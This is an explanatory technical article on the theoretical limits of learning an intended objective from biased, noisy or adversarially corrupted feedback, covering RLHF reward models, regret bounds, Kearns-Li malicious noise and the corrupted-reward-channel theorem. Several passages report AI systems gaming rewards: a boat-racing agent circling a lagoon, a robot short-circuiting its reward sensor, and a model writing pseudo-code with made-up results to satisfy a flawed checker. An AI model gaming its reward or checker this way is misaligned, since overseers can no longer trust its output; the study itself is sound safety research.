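# When an overseer's feedback cannot reveal the intended objective: limits on learning from corrupted feedback

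## What an overseer's feedback is meant to reveal, and how it can be corrupted

Learning from feedback trains an AI system on judgments about its behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot write down a formula for what they want. For example, nobody has an equation for a helpful answer, but most people can choose the better of two answers. The overseer is the person, group or model that gives the judgments, the learner is the system being trained, and the intended objective is what the learner should optimise. The judgments are evidence about that objective, but they can be wrong. Theorists use "corruption" for any difference between the feedback and what the intended objective implies, whether it comes from malice, a mistake or a bias. They ask how much corruption a learner can withstand, and at what point the judgments stop being evidence about the intended objective.

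### From judgments to a reward

The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that the ones people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, the language model trains by trial and error to produce high-scoring answers, under a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. The overseer never states an objective, so the reward model has to infer one from the choices.

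The inference needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that the overseer prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing, and no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. The formula can also be used to infer the difference in reward from how often the overseer picks each answer. If an overseer picks A four times in five, the implied lead is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Training fits scores to all the comparisons at once by minimizing the average of the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),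 which is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores and 0.05 for a pair where the chosen answer leads by 3.

Besides reward models trained on comparisons, Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from single answers that someone has labelled correct or incorrect. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the overseer is a program, such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests, that computes the reward directly.

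Success is measured by regret, which is how much worse the learner does on the intended objective than the best available policy (a rule for choosing what to do). Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, add up this shortfall over every round of learning. They measure it against an ideal judge who follows the intended objective without bias, although the learner sees only labels from imperfect judges. A learner can therefore agree with every label it received and still have large regret.

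### An overseer who favours confident answers

Suppose an overseer compares pairs of answers to 100 equally common kinds of question and always picks the more confident answer. That answer is accurate on 80 kinds and wrong on the other 20, where the hesitant answer is right.

Two explanations fit the feedback. The overseer may value accuracy but be fooled by confident phrasing on 20% of questions, or it may value confidence and have made no errors. Accuracy and confidence are rival objectives because each is coherent and explains the same feedback, but they favour different answers on a share h = 0.2 of the questions (the disagreement share). The corrupted fraction of the feedback, η, is 0.2 if the overseer values accuracy and zero if it values confidence. With one point scored for each answer the intended objective favours, a learner that always gives the confident answer has a regret of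 20 points per 100 questions if accuracy was the aim, and none if confidence was.

The example simplifies a bias that experimenters have found in real annotators. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used different instructions to make models write more or less assertively, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they were less likely to spot them in assertive responses. The experiment did not completely isolate the effect of assertiveness, since the instruction to be less assertive also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and more assertive responses tended to be more complex.

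Citations can mislead overseers in the same way as a confident tone. On *Search Arena* (2025), where users compare answers from models with web search, irrelevant citations raised an answer's standing almost as much as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about the scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that supported the claim. So the same cue can mislead one group of overseers and not another.

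It is harder to tell when such a cue is an error. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated after stating which qualities mattered to them. Features the survey never asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of the stated qualities. This looks like bias, but the association with length may partly reflect a preference that the survey missed, since people who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave length less weight in their ratings.

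### Noise, systematic error and deliberate corruption

Wrong feedback comes in three kinds, which differ in what a learner can do about them. The first is random noise, such as a misclick or a moment's inattention. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines it as error that depends on nothing about the question or answer except whether the answer is correct. The second is systematic error, which depends on other features of the question or answer and so recurs on the same kind of question. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, attributes it to causes including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The agenda assumes that outputs have a quality someone could in theory know. Without such a standard, the word "error" has no meaning, and the overseer who values confidence has not made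 one. The third kind is deliberate corruption, where someone chooses which judgments to falsify and may know how the learner works.

A small calculation shows how the first two differ. Suppose the learner collects several independent judgments on each of the 100 kinds of question and accepts the majority judgment. For three overseers, the table gives the expected number of kinds on which the majority is wrong when the intended objective is accuracy.

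| Judgments per kind | Wrong 20% of the time on every kind | Always wrong on 20 kinds, right on 80 | Wrong 60% of the time on 20 kinds, right on 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 20 | 13.7 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 20 | 16.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The first two overseers have the same error rate, but repetition almost eliminates the first one's errors and leaves the second one's unchanged. The third starts with the fewest mistakes but gets worse with more data, because repetition converges on the overseer's more frequent answer, which is wrong on those 20 kinds of question. For repetition to correct errors, the overseer must be right more than half the time on each kind of question, and an average over all kinds can hide a failure on some. In a Bradley-Terry model, the first overseer's noise shrinks the accurate answer's lead to 1.39, while the second overseer's bias gives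 the wrong answer the higher score.

Adding overseers who share a bias helps no more than collecting more judgments from the same overseer. Shi and colleagues note that extra sources of feedback reduce variance but do not by themselves stop bias from accumulating. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, an essay from the UK institute, argues that sampling an overseer enough times can overcome noise, but that systematic errors require different questions.

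For right-or-wrong ratings the arithmetic is similar. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, and the errors are random, the average gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b. The factor is 0.6 when both rates are 20%, and zero when both are 50%, which leaves nothing to learn from. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that a language model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test when the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped at random, a factor of only 0.2. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. But another model collapsed at 30% flips, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

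Egashira and colleagues tested this contrast by training models to add decimal numbers, using a checker with deliberately planted errors. Random noise mostly delayed learning. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance stalled below the level reached with an accurate checker. When the word was "python", the model began writing pseudo-code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur. The confident overseer makes the more harmful kind of mistake, since it rewards wrong answers that the learner can readily produce.

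*AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the account that best predicts human answers also predicts the humans' errors. In the running example, "the overseer picks the confident answer" predicts every judgment, while "the overseer picks the accurate answer" predicts 80 in 100, so a learner that fits the feedback better moves away from accuracy. The essay also argues that perfectly maximising human ratings would be fatal. Unlike the point about prediction, that claim depends on further assumptions about how powerful the learner is.

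Someone who corrupts feedback deliberately can choose which judgments to falsify. If they can falsify 20% of an honest overseer's judgments, they could scatter the changes, which would then average out, or put them all on the 20 kinds where the confident answer is wrong, which would reproduce the biased record exactly. Theorists often study an adversary even when they suspect no malice, because a guarantee that holds against every pattern of corruption of a given size also covers a bias of that size.

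### Limits on information and limits on algorithms

A learner can fail because it cannot extract the answer from the data, or because the data do not contain the answer. The first is a computational limit, which a faster machine or a cleverer method can raise. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them may take more computation than anyone has available. The confident overseer illustrates the second, a limit on information. Its feedback is the same whether it values accuracy or confidence, so a learner could not tell which it values even with unlimited computing power and unlimited further judgments of the same sort. These two explanations of the feedback are indistinguishable, meaning that they give every possible record of feedback the same probability.

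Shi and colleagues found both sorts of loss in a single problem. A simple method that pools all labels as if they were unbiased can lose far more than necessary. Giving less weight to uncertain comparisons removes most of the excess. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to the total bias in the feedback.

The proof, like most results in this field, is about the worst case. A worst-case guarantee means that regret stays under some level in every situation the assumptions allow. A worst-case lower bound means that every algorithm has at least some level of regret in at least one of those situations. In the running example, a learner that always gives the confident answer loses nothing if confidence is intended and 20 points per 100 questions if accuracy is, so its worst case is 20. A learner that always gives the accurate answer also has a worst case of 20, which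 occurs when confidence is intended. One that tosses a coin on the 20 contested kinds of question loses 10 on average under either objective. No policy has a lower worst case, because the losses under the two objectives always add up to 20.

A typical overseer may not be as bad as the worst one, and the users of *SciArena* were not, at least when it came to citations. But the worst case deserves more weight here than in most of statistics, because a learner optimizing for high scores tends to find the overseer's mistakes. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted answers that were merely close to correct, and within about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave.

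### When average regret is the right measure

Regret adds up small losses, so it suits settings where losses are small. The essay *Low Stakes Alignment* calls a setting low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little and we care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to come within about ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve, so the allowed total loss grows with T while the average per decision shrinks towards zero. If ρ and k are both 1 and we ignore constant factors, the allowed loss is 100 points over 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 each, and 1,000 points over a million, or 0.001 each.

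Low average regret is little reassurance when a single mistake can be irreparable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that the usual goal of bringing average regret to zero permits arbitrarily many and arbitrarily severe mistakes. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up payoffs. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has a high average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe across 10,000 rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Their goal, which *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also adopts, is for total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero as the time horizon grows.

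Corrupted feedback can still do harm when the stakes are low, however. *Low Stakes Alignment* warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which humans understand, and it assumes a perfect objective when it argues that retraining keeps losses small. The confident overseer does not provide one. If accuracy was intended, a learner trained on the overseer's choices loses 0.2 points per question, and retraining it on more of those choices does not reduce the loss. The total is 2,000 points over 10,000 questions, compared with the roughly 100 that the low-stakes goal allowed.

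## Testing whether two objectives would produce the same feedback

An overseer who always picks the confident answer leaves the same record whether it values accuracy or confidence, and this is easy to see by inspection. Real records are often less clear, because an overseer may pick the confident answer on most of the contested questions but not all of them. Two objectives might still explain such a record equally well, or one might explain it slightly better, in which case further judgments would eventually show which objective fits. Statisticians have a standard calculation for telling these cases apart. They describe two worlds that differ in their objective, work out how much the feedback from the two worlds overlaps, and convert the overlap into a loss that no learner can avoid.

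### Two worlds and one judgment

A world here is an objective together with a pattern of error. An overseer's choices depend on both, so a world determines the feedback distribution, which is the probability of each possible record.

This version of the running example makes the overseer less consistent. The confident answer is still wrong on 20 of 100 kinds of question. In the accuracy world, the overseer wants accurate answers, but confident phrasing fools it in 60% of its judgments on those 20 kinds. In the confidence world, it wants confident answers, but through inattention it picks the hesitant one in 20% of its judgments on the same kinds. On the other 80 kinds, its choices have the same probabilities in both worlds, so only the 20 contested kinds can help distinguish the two worlds.

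Now a learner sees one judgment on a contested question. The overseer picks the confident answer with probability 60% in the accuracy world and 80% in the confidence world. The learner's best guess is the confidence world if the overseer picked the confident answer, and the accuracy world otherwise. This guess is wrong 60% of the time in the accuracy world and 20% of the time in the confidence world, so its average error rate is 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

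Total variation distance measures how much better than a coin toss a learner can do. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions p and q give to the same event. An equivalent formula is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible records x. In the example the distance is 0.2. The best possible guess has an average error of (1 − TV)/2, which gives the 40% above. At a distance of zero the learner can only toss a coin, and at a distance of 1 it never errs.

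A wrong guess matters only if it costs something. For any policy, add its regret in one world to its regret in the other, and let L be the smallest total that any policy can achieve. In the running example the total is always 20 points per 100 questions, so L is 20. Every learner then has, in at least one of the worlds, an expected regret of at least

(L/2) × (1 − TV).

The bound holds because, whatever the learner does after seeing a record x, its regrets in the two worlds add up to at least L. Each record therefore adds at least ½ × L × min(p(x), q(x)) to the average of the two expected regrets. The minimums sum to 1 − TV over all records, so the average is at least ½ × L × (1 − TV), and the larger expected regret is at least the average. After one contested judgment, the bound is 10 × 0.8, or 8 points per 100 questions. For the overseer who always picks the confident answer, TV stays at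 zero and the bound at 10.

Both parts of the formula are necessary, since two worlds can look identical without causing the learner any difficulty. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a paper on learning from an expert's demonstrations, gives a single-state example in which an expert always takes action A, but 20% of the demonstrations are corrupted and show action B. An expert who takes B a fifth of the time, with no corruption, would produce the same demonstrations. So would one who takes B one time in nine, with 10% corruption. The paper concludes that if the expert who always takes A gets far more reward than the mixed one, no learner can perform well without further assumptions. But in that case the learner can always take A, which matches the better expert and beats the other. The difficulty arises only if B is the better action in the world where the expert sometimes takes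 it. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0 in the consistent expert's world, and the rewards are reversed in the mixed expert's world. A learner's shortfalls against the two experts then add up to 0.2 per decision, so it must fall short by at least 0.1 in one of the worlds.

### From one judgment to many

Total variation is awkward for long records, because ten judgments do not have ten times the distance of one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is easier to handle:

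KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over records drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the record is under p than under q. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For one contested judgment, it is 0.092 with the confidence world as p and 0.105 with the accuracy world as p. Either direction gives a valid bound, and the smaller divergence gives the stronger one. Divergences add across independent judgments, so using the smaller value, 10 contested judgments have a divergence of 0.92 and 50 have 4.6. If the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, the total is the sum of the expected divergences from each round.

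The next step is to get from the divergence back to total variation. The textbook route is Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), but once the divergence passes 2 the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality excludes nothing. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality,

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)),

always excludes something. Pinsker's inequality is the tighter of the two up to a divergence of about 1.594, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018), and Bretagnolle-Huber is tighter beyond that.

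One of Canonne's proofs is short enough to follow with the figures for a single judgment. Adding the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome gives 1 − TV, which is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Adding the larger ones gives 1 + TV, which is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Their product, 1 − TV², is 0.96. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this product is at least (Σ √(p(x)q(x)))², which is 0.952. By Jensen's inequality, that square is at least e^(−KL), which is 0.913. So 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), and rearranging gives the result.

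Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, uses much the same steps to bound the error directly. Any test based on n independent judgments has an error probability of at least ¼e^(−n·KL) in at least one of the worlds. In the example, this minimum is 10% after 10 contested judgments and 0.26% after 50, which means a regret of at least 2 points per 100 questions after 10 judgments and at least 0.05 after 50. A learner needs at least 36 contested judgments to push the error below 1% in both worlds.

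The divergence accumulates faster when the worlds differ more. Canonne compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε. The number of tosses needed to tell them apart grows with 1/ε², so halving the bias quadruples it, but it grows only with the logarithm of the certainty required. If there is any difference, however small, the bound on the error falls exponentially as judgments accumulate. If there is none, the divergence stays at zero and more judgments do not lower the bound.

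### A rival that matches exactly

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) showed how to construct an exact match for any objective. In its model, an agent moves between states. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes C_s(R(s)), where C_s is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In the lagoon, the corruption function turns a true reward of zero into a high observed one. In another example, an imagined household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

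The agent does not know the reward function R or the corruption function C, only the class of possibilities they come from. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the class contains every reward function and every corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

For the proof, take any R and C and build a rival world in which every reward is reversed and the corruption compensates:

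R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The agent observes the same reward in both worlds, because C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)). In the shower, for example, the true reward might be 0, which the corruption function turns into 1. In the rival world, the true reward is 1 and the agent observes it correctly.

Since the observations are the same, any policy behaves the same way in both worlds. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the rival world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The highest total in the rival world is then t − m. So the policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the rival. These add up to M − m whatever G is, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2. When R and C are chosen to make M − m as large as possible, M − m is the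 regret of the worst policy in the worst case, which completes the proof. In the two-world method's terms, TV is zero and L is M − m.

In the running example, let each of the 100 kinds of question come up once, for one point each. Then M is 100, m is 0, and no learner can guarantee a regret below 50. The number is larger than the 10 points found earlier because the theorem admits more rivals. Four objectives fit a record in which the overseer always picks the confident answer:

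| What the overseer wants | Kinds of question with corrupted feedback | Regret of always answering confidently |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate answers | 20 | 20 |
| Inaccurate answers | 80 | 80 |
| Hesitant answers | 100 | 100 |

Nothing in the feedback justifies dismissing the last two rows. Most people would dismiss them anyway, probably correctly, because of what they already believe about overseers. Without those rows, L falls from 100 to 20 and the bound from 50 to 10. The choice between accuracy and confidence remains, which is the one someone training a model would worry about.

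Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because if any corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. They take the result as a reason to state exactly what that connection is supposed to be. Baking cakes instead of entering the shower is no safer for the robot, because the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one. The theorem also applies to agents that learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, such as a supervisor's evaluations or stories, since every source could be corrupt in a consistent way.

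The lagoon and the shower both have a high observed reward and a true reward close to zero, so they violate the natural assumption that the two rewards never differ by more than a small amount. Limiting how many states can be corrupt removes the extreme rivals, but Everitt and colleagues show that for some agents even two corrupt states are enough.

In this construction, an agent can move to any of 100 states and stay there, and the states' observed rewards are spread evenly from 0.01 to 1. One agent maximises the observed reward. A more careful agent starts with a prior over all the possibilities, treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, and maximises the true reward it expects. After exploring, each agent settles on the state it considers best. But there is a world with the same observations in which that state has a true reward of 0.01 and the state with the lowest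 observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt. In that world, either agent loses 0.99 per step in the long run, which is nearly the most it could lose. For the careful agent, the result requires a prior that ends up preferring one state to all the others, as almost every prior does. The result also depends on the agent committing to a single state. An agent that picked among the 100 states at random would lose about half as much.

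### A rival that matches partially

When two worlds produce exactly the same feedback, the learner gains nothing from more of it. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper from September 2025, considers worlds that differ slightly and shows how easy it is to confuse this case with an exact match. It models RLHF as a series of randomly drawn questions, and on each one the learner can ask the overseer to compare two actions, A and B. The two worlds disagree about which action is better on a share h of the questions. On the rest, the labels carry no information about which world is real. The labels on the contested questions have a small bias b, so the overseer gives a particular label with probability ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other. The loss from acting on the wrong world is γ.

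Take h = 0.05 and b = 0.1. In the running example this means 5 contested kinds of question in 100, with labels that split 60 to 40. The divergence of one contested label is

2b × ln((1 + 2b)/(1 − 2b)) = 0.2 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.081.

Only one question in 20 is contested, so the average divergence per query is 0.05 × 0.081, or about 0.004. With the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, Gaikwad obtains a lower bound on the worst-case gap after n queries:

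gap ≥ (γ/4) × e^(−0.004n).

For the gap to fall to 1% of γ, n must be at least ln(25)/0.00405, or about 790.

Gaikwad also gives a procedure in which the learner draws questions until it has labels on T contested ones, then goes with the majority. The chance that the majority points to the wrong world is at most e^(−2Tb²). Lowering this bound to 1% requires T = ln(100)/(2 × 0.01), or about 230, which takes about 230/0.05 = 4,600 queries. The number of queries needed to remove 99% of the loss is therefore between 790 and 4,600. A normal approximation to the majority vote puts it near 2,700.

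The same two formulas give the range for other values:

| Contested share h | Label bias b | At least this many queries for a gap of 1% | This many are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 190 | 1,150 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 790 | 4,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 80,000 | 460,000 |
| 0.05 | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A bias ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as many queries, and a contested share five times smaller needs five times as many. At worst, telling the worlds apart takes many queries. But in the abstract of his paper, Gaikwad claims that any learning algorithm needs "exponentially many samples" to do so, and gives their number as exp(nhb²) in the notation used here. That does not follow from the theorem, in which the bound on the gap shrinks exponentially. The formula also doesn't work as a count of samples, because n is already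 the number of queries, and with n = 4,600 the formula comes to 10.

The abstract also claims that a "calibration oracle", which identifies the contested questions for the learner, would overcome the exponential barrier. With it, about 1/(hb²) queries are supposed to be enough. But the lower bound for learners without the oracle is of the same order, apart from a logarithm, so the paper has not shown that the oracle helps. The contested questions are also the same in both worlds, so a learner that only has to decide between these two worlds already knows them and can follow the 4,600-query procedure without the oracle.

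An oracle could still be useful to a learner that lacked this knowledge. Suppose such a learner counted all the labels together, and labels on uncontested questions split evenly between A and B. Then 50.5% of all labels would favour A in one world and 49.5% in the other. By the same normal approximation, the learner would need about 54,000 labels instead of 2,700. The factor of 20 is 1/h, which is not exponential. An oracle could also save the overseer's time. Gaikwad's n is the number of questions drawn, whether or not the learner asks for labels on them, so a learner with the oracle could draw 4,600 questions and ask for labels on only the 230 contested ones.

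### Better in which world?

There is a more serious problem in how the paper describes the labels. In the third version, dated 15 September, the overseer favours the action that is truly better with probability ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other. The paper also reverses the rewards between the worlds, so that A is better in one and B in the other. Whether the learner can ever succeed depends on whether "truly better" refers to the world in question or to one fixed action. With b = 0.1, there are three possible overseers:

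| How the overseer labels contested questions | Labels favouring A when A is better | Labels favouring A when B is better | Can more labels separate the worlds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time in both worlds | 60% | 40% | Yes |
| Wrong 60% of the time in both worlds | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Right 60% of the time when A is better, wrong 60% of the time when B is better | 60% | 60% | No |

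Read literally, the third version describes the overseer in the bottom row. This overseer favours B with probability 40% when B is better, so it favours A with probability 60% whichever is better. The two label distributions are therefore identical, their divergence is zero, and the worst-case gap is at least γ/2 after any number of queries. With one point at stake on each question, that is at least 2.5 points per 100 questions. The oracle does not help, because it marks the same questions in both worlds. On this reading, the paper's theorem that the oracle is sufficient is false, and its lower bound is true but far too weak.

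The proofs instead assume that a label has a 60% chance of favouring A in one world and a 40% chance in the other, which follows if "truly better" always refers to A. On this reading the calculations above are correct, and learning is only slow. But this overseer is the one in the top row, who is right more often than not in both worlds, so its errors on contested questions are ordinary noise that repetition removes. The abstract compares the feedback to a broken compass that points the wrong way in certain regions, but the proofs do not model feedback of that kind.

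The bottom row resembles the case of the confident overseer. Let A be the confident answer and B the hesitant one. An overseer who values confidence and picks A 60% of the time gives the same labels as one who values accuracy but is fooled into picking A 60% of the time.

The second version of the paper, posted five days before the third, has the overseer in the middle row and makes a stronger claim. The better action on a contested question has a reward of ½ + γ and the worse one ½ − γ. The theorem gives a constant gap of at least γ/5, which the paper calls irreducible. But it requires 8hnb² ≤ c, for some constant c. If c is 1, the theorem applies to the example only if the learner asks at most 250 questions (n ≤ 250).

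The constant is also too large. A learner that ignores all feedback and tosses a coin on every contested question averages ½ on those questions, so it loses γ on a share h of all questions, whichever world it is in. With h = 0.05, its gap is 0.05γ, a quarter of the claimed minimum. The same learner contradicts the theorem whenever h is below 0.2. The proof sketch correctly gives the loss from choosing the wrong world as 2hγ, but the result omits the factor h. The third version replaced the constant gap with the bound that shrinks as the number of queries grows.

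The overseer in the middle row is wrong more often than right, but a learner can still succeed by choosing the action that fewer labels favour, provided it knows the overseer is usually wrong. Suppose 40% of the labels on contested questions favour A. A is the better action if the overseer is usually wrong, and B is better if the overseer is usually right. A learner that has to allow for both kinds of overseer again faces two objectives that could produce exactly the same feedback, so in the worst case it can do no better than toss a coin.

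## How large a corrupted fraction makes the objective unrecoverable

So far, each world has had a fixed pattern of error. Developers rarely know this pattern. At best they can limit how much of the feedback could be corrupt, for example by arguing that no more than one judgment in ten is. To find out how much such a limit helps, theorists imagine an adversary who can corrupt up to that share of the feedback in the most damaging way. If the adversary can make two objectives produce the same feedback, the two-world bound applies in full.

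### Corrupting half of the disagreement

Suppose the overseer wants accurate answers and judges each of the 100 kinds of question once. The adversary switches some judgments from the accurate answer to the confident one, but only on the 20 contested kinds. On the other 80, the accurate answer is also the confident one, so a switched judgment would count equally against both objectives.

| Judgments switched | Conflicts with accuracy | Conflicts with confidence | Better fit |
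|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | Accuracy |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | Accuracy |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | Confidence |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | Confidence |

When η is below h/2, a learner can choose correctly between these two objectives by taking the one that conflicts with fewer judgments. The intended objective conflicts with at most a share η of the judgments and the rival with at least h − η, which is larger. This rule fails at h/2, here 10%, because the contested judgments split evenly. An adversary in the confidence world could produce the same record by switching the other 10. The two worlds are then indistinguishable, so the minimum regret of 10 points per 100 questions again applies to every learner. At h, here 20%, the record is exactly what an honest overseer who values confidence would give.

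Corrupting fewer judgments sometimes helps the adversary. Suppose a developer is certain that at most 15% of the judgments are corrupt. If the overseer intended accuracy, a record that always favours the confident answer would require 20% corruption, so the developer could conclude from such a record that the overseer values confidence. An adversary who can corrupt up to 15% of the judgments does more damage by stopping at 10%, because the record then fits both objectives.

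Knowing only an upper limit on corruption is also much less informative than knowing the error rate. The previous section described two overseers who each pick the confident answer in 60% of contested judgments. One wants accuracy and is fooled into picking the confident answer, which corrupts 12% of all judgments. The other wants confidence and errs in the remaining 40% of contested judgments, which corrupts 8% of all judgments. A developer who knows only that corruption is at most 12% therefore can't rule out either overseer.

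The developer also cannot measure the corruption by checking how well the best candidate fits the feedback. That check works for random errors. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that the best-fitting candidate's conflict rate approaches the true error rate as data accumulate, provided the intended objective is among the candidates. But when an adversary chooses the errors, as in the table, the best candidate's conflicts rise to 10 and then fall back to zero as the true corruption rises to 20, so the feedback looks free of errors when the adversary has entirely replaced the objective.

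### What the adversary may change

Learning theorists use three main models of adversarial corruption, and the same percentage does different amounts of damage in each.

Leslie Valiant introduced the malicious noise model in 1985, when he added errors to his theory of learning from examples. In this model, an adversary gains control of each judgment independently with probability η. The adversary can replace both the question and the label with anything, but cannot choose which judgments it controls.

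Under nasty noise, the adversary sees all the honest examples before choosing which ones to replace and what to replace them with (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999, *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*). The number of replacements is still random, and on average they make up a fraction η of the examples.

Label-only corruption, which theorists call nasty classification noise, gives the adversary the same choice of targets but does not let it change the questions. Agnostic noise requires the adversary to settle on a rule for corrupting labels before seeing any data. This describes a biased overseer well, because the overseer's habits do not depend on which questions turn up. Malicious and nasty noise matter when whoever corrupts the judgments can also influence the questions, for instance on a public site where users write the prompts and rate the answers.

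In the running example, an adversary who can choose targets needs to switch 10 judgments in 100. A malicious adversary cannot remove the 20 honest judgments on contested questions, so it must add 20 false ones to balance them. Corrupt judgments then make up 20 of 120, or 16.7% of the total.

### The Kearns and Li limit

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li turned this balancing trick into a general limit. They used Valiant's definition of success, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner sees labelled examples and outputs a rule for answering future questions. With high probability, the rule must be wrong on less than a fraction ε of those questions, no matter how common each kind of question is.

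Diochnos gives a short version of the proof that needs only two questions, u and v. Question u makes up 1 − ε of all questions and v the remaining ε. Two candidate objectives agree on u and disagree on v, so a rule that gets v wrong has an error of ε and fails.

Whenever the adversary gets the chance, it presents v with the wrong label. The learner then sees v with the right label at a rate of (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at a rate of η. The two rates are equal when

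η = ε / (1 + ε).

For ε = 10%, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Out of 1,100 judgments, 1,000 are honest, with 900 on u and 100 on v. The other 100 are corrupted and show v with the opposite label. If the rival objective were the intended one, the two groups of 100 would swap roles and the record would look the same. An adversary who controls a larger fraction can judge honestly with the excess, so the objective remains unrecoverable.

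The limit holds even with unlimited data and computing power. Kearns and Li say informally that 90% accuracy requires fewer than about 10% corrupted examples. They also proved that, with enough examples, a learner succeeds by choosing a rule that nearly minimises conflicts with them, as long as the corrupted fraction η is below a quarter of the allowed error ε. For 90% accuracy, this guarantees success when corruption is below 2.5%, which is well short of the limit.

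The proof sets the probability of v equal to ε, the error the learner is allowed. Getting v wrong would not count as failure if v were rarer, and the adversary would need more false judgments to balance the honest ones if v were more common. The threshold ε/(1 + ε) therefore applies to a rival objective that differs from the intended one just enough for choosing it to count as failure. Other rivals have their own thresholds.

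### Why the literature gives two figures

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, states the limit as 2ε/(1 + 2ε). For ε = 10% that is 16.7%, almost twice the figure above. The two figures are compatible because the larger one applies when the learner may answer some questions by tossing a coin.

A deterministic rule always gives the same answer to v, so under one of the two objectives it is wrong every time v comes up and has an error of ε. A rule that answers v by a fair coin toss is wrong half the time under either objective, so its error is ε/2. To raise that error to ε, the adversary needs a contested question that comes up twice as often. Replacing ε with 2ε in ε/(1 + ε) gives Servedio's figure, 2ε/(1 + 2ε).

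The learner has to toss the coin again each time. If it tosses once and keeps the result, its rule has error ε with probability 1/2, so it does not succeed with high probability. The expected regret is the same either way, so the two-world bound from the previous section does not distinguish the two approaches.

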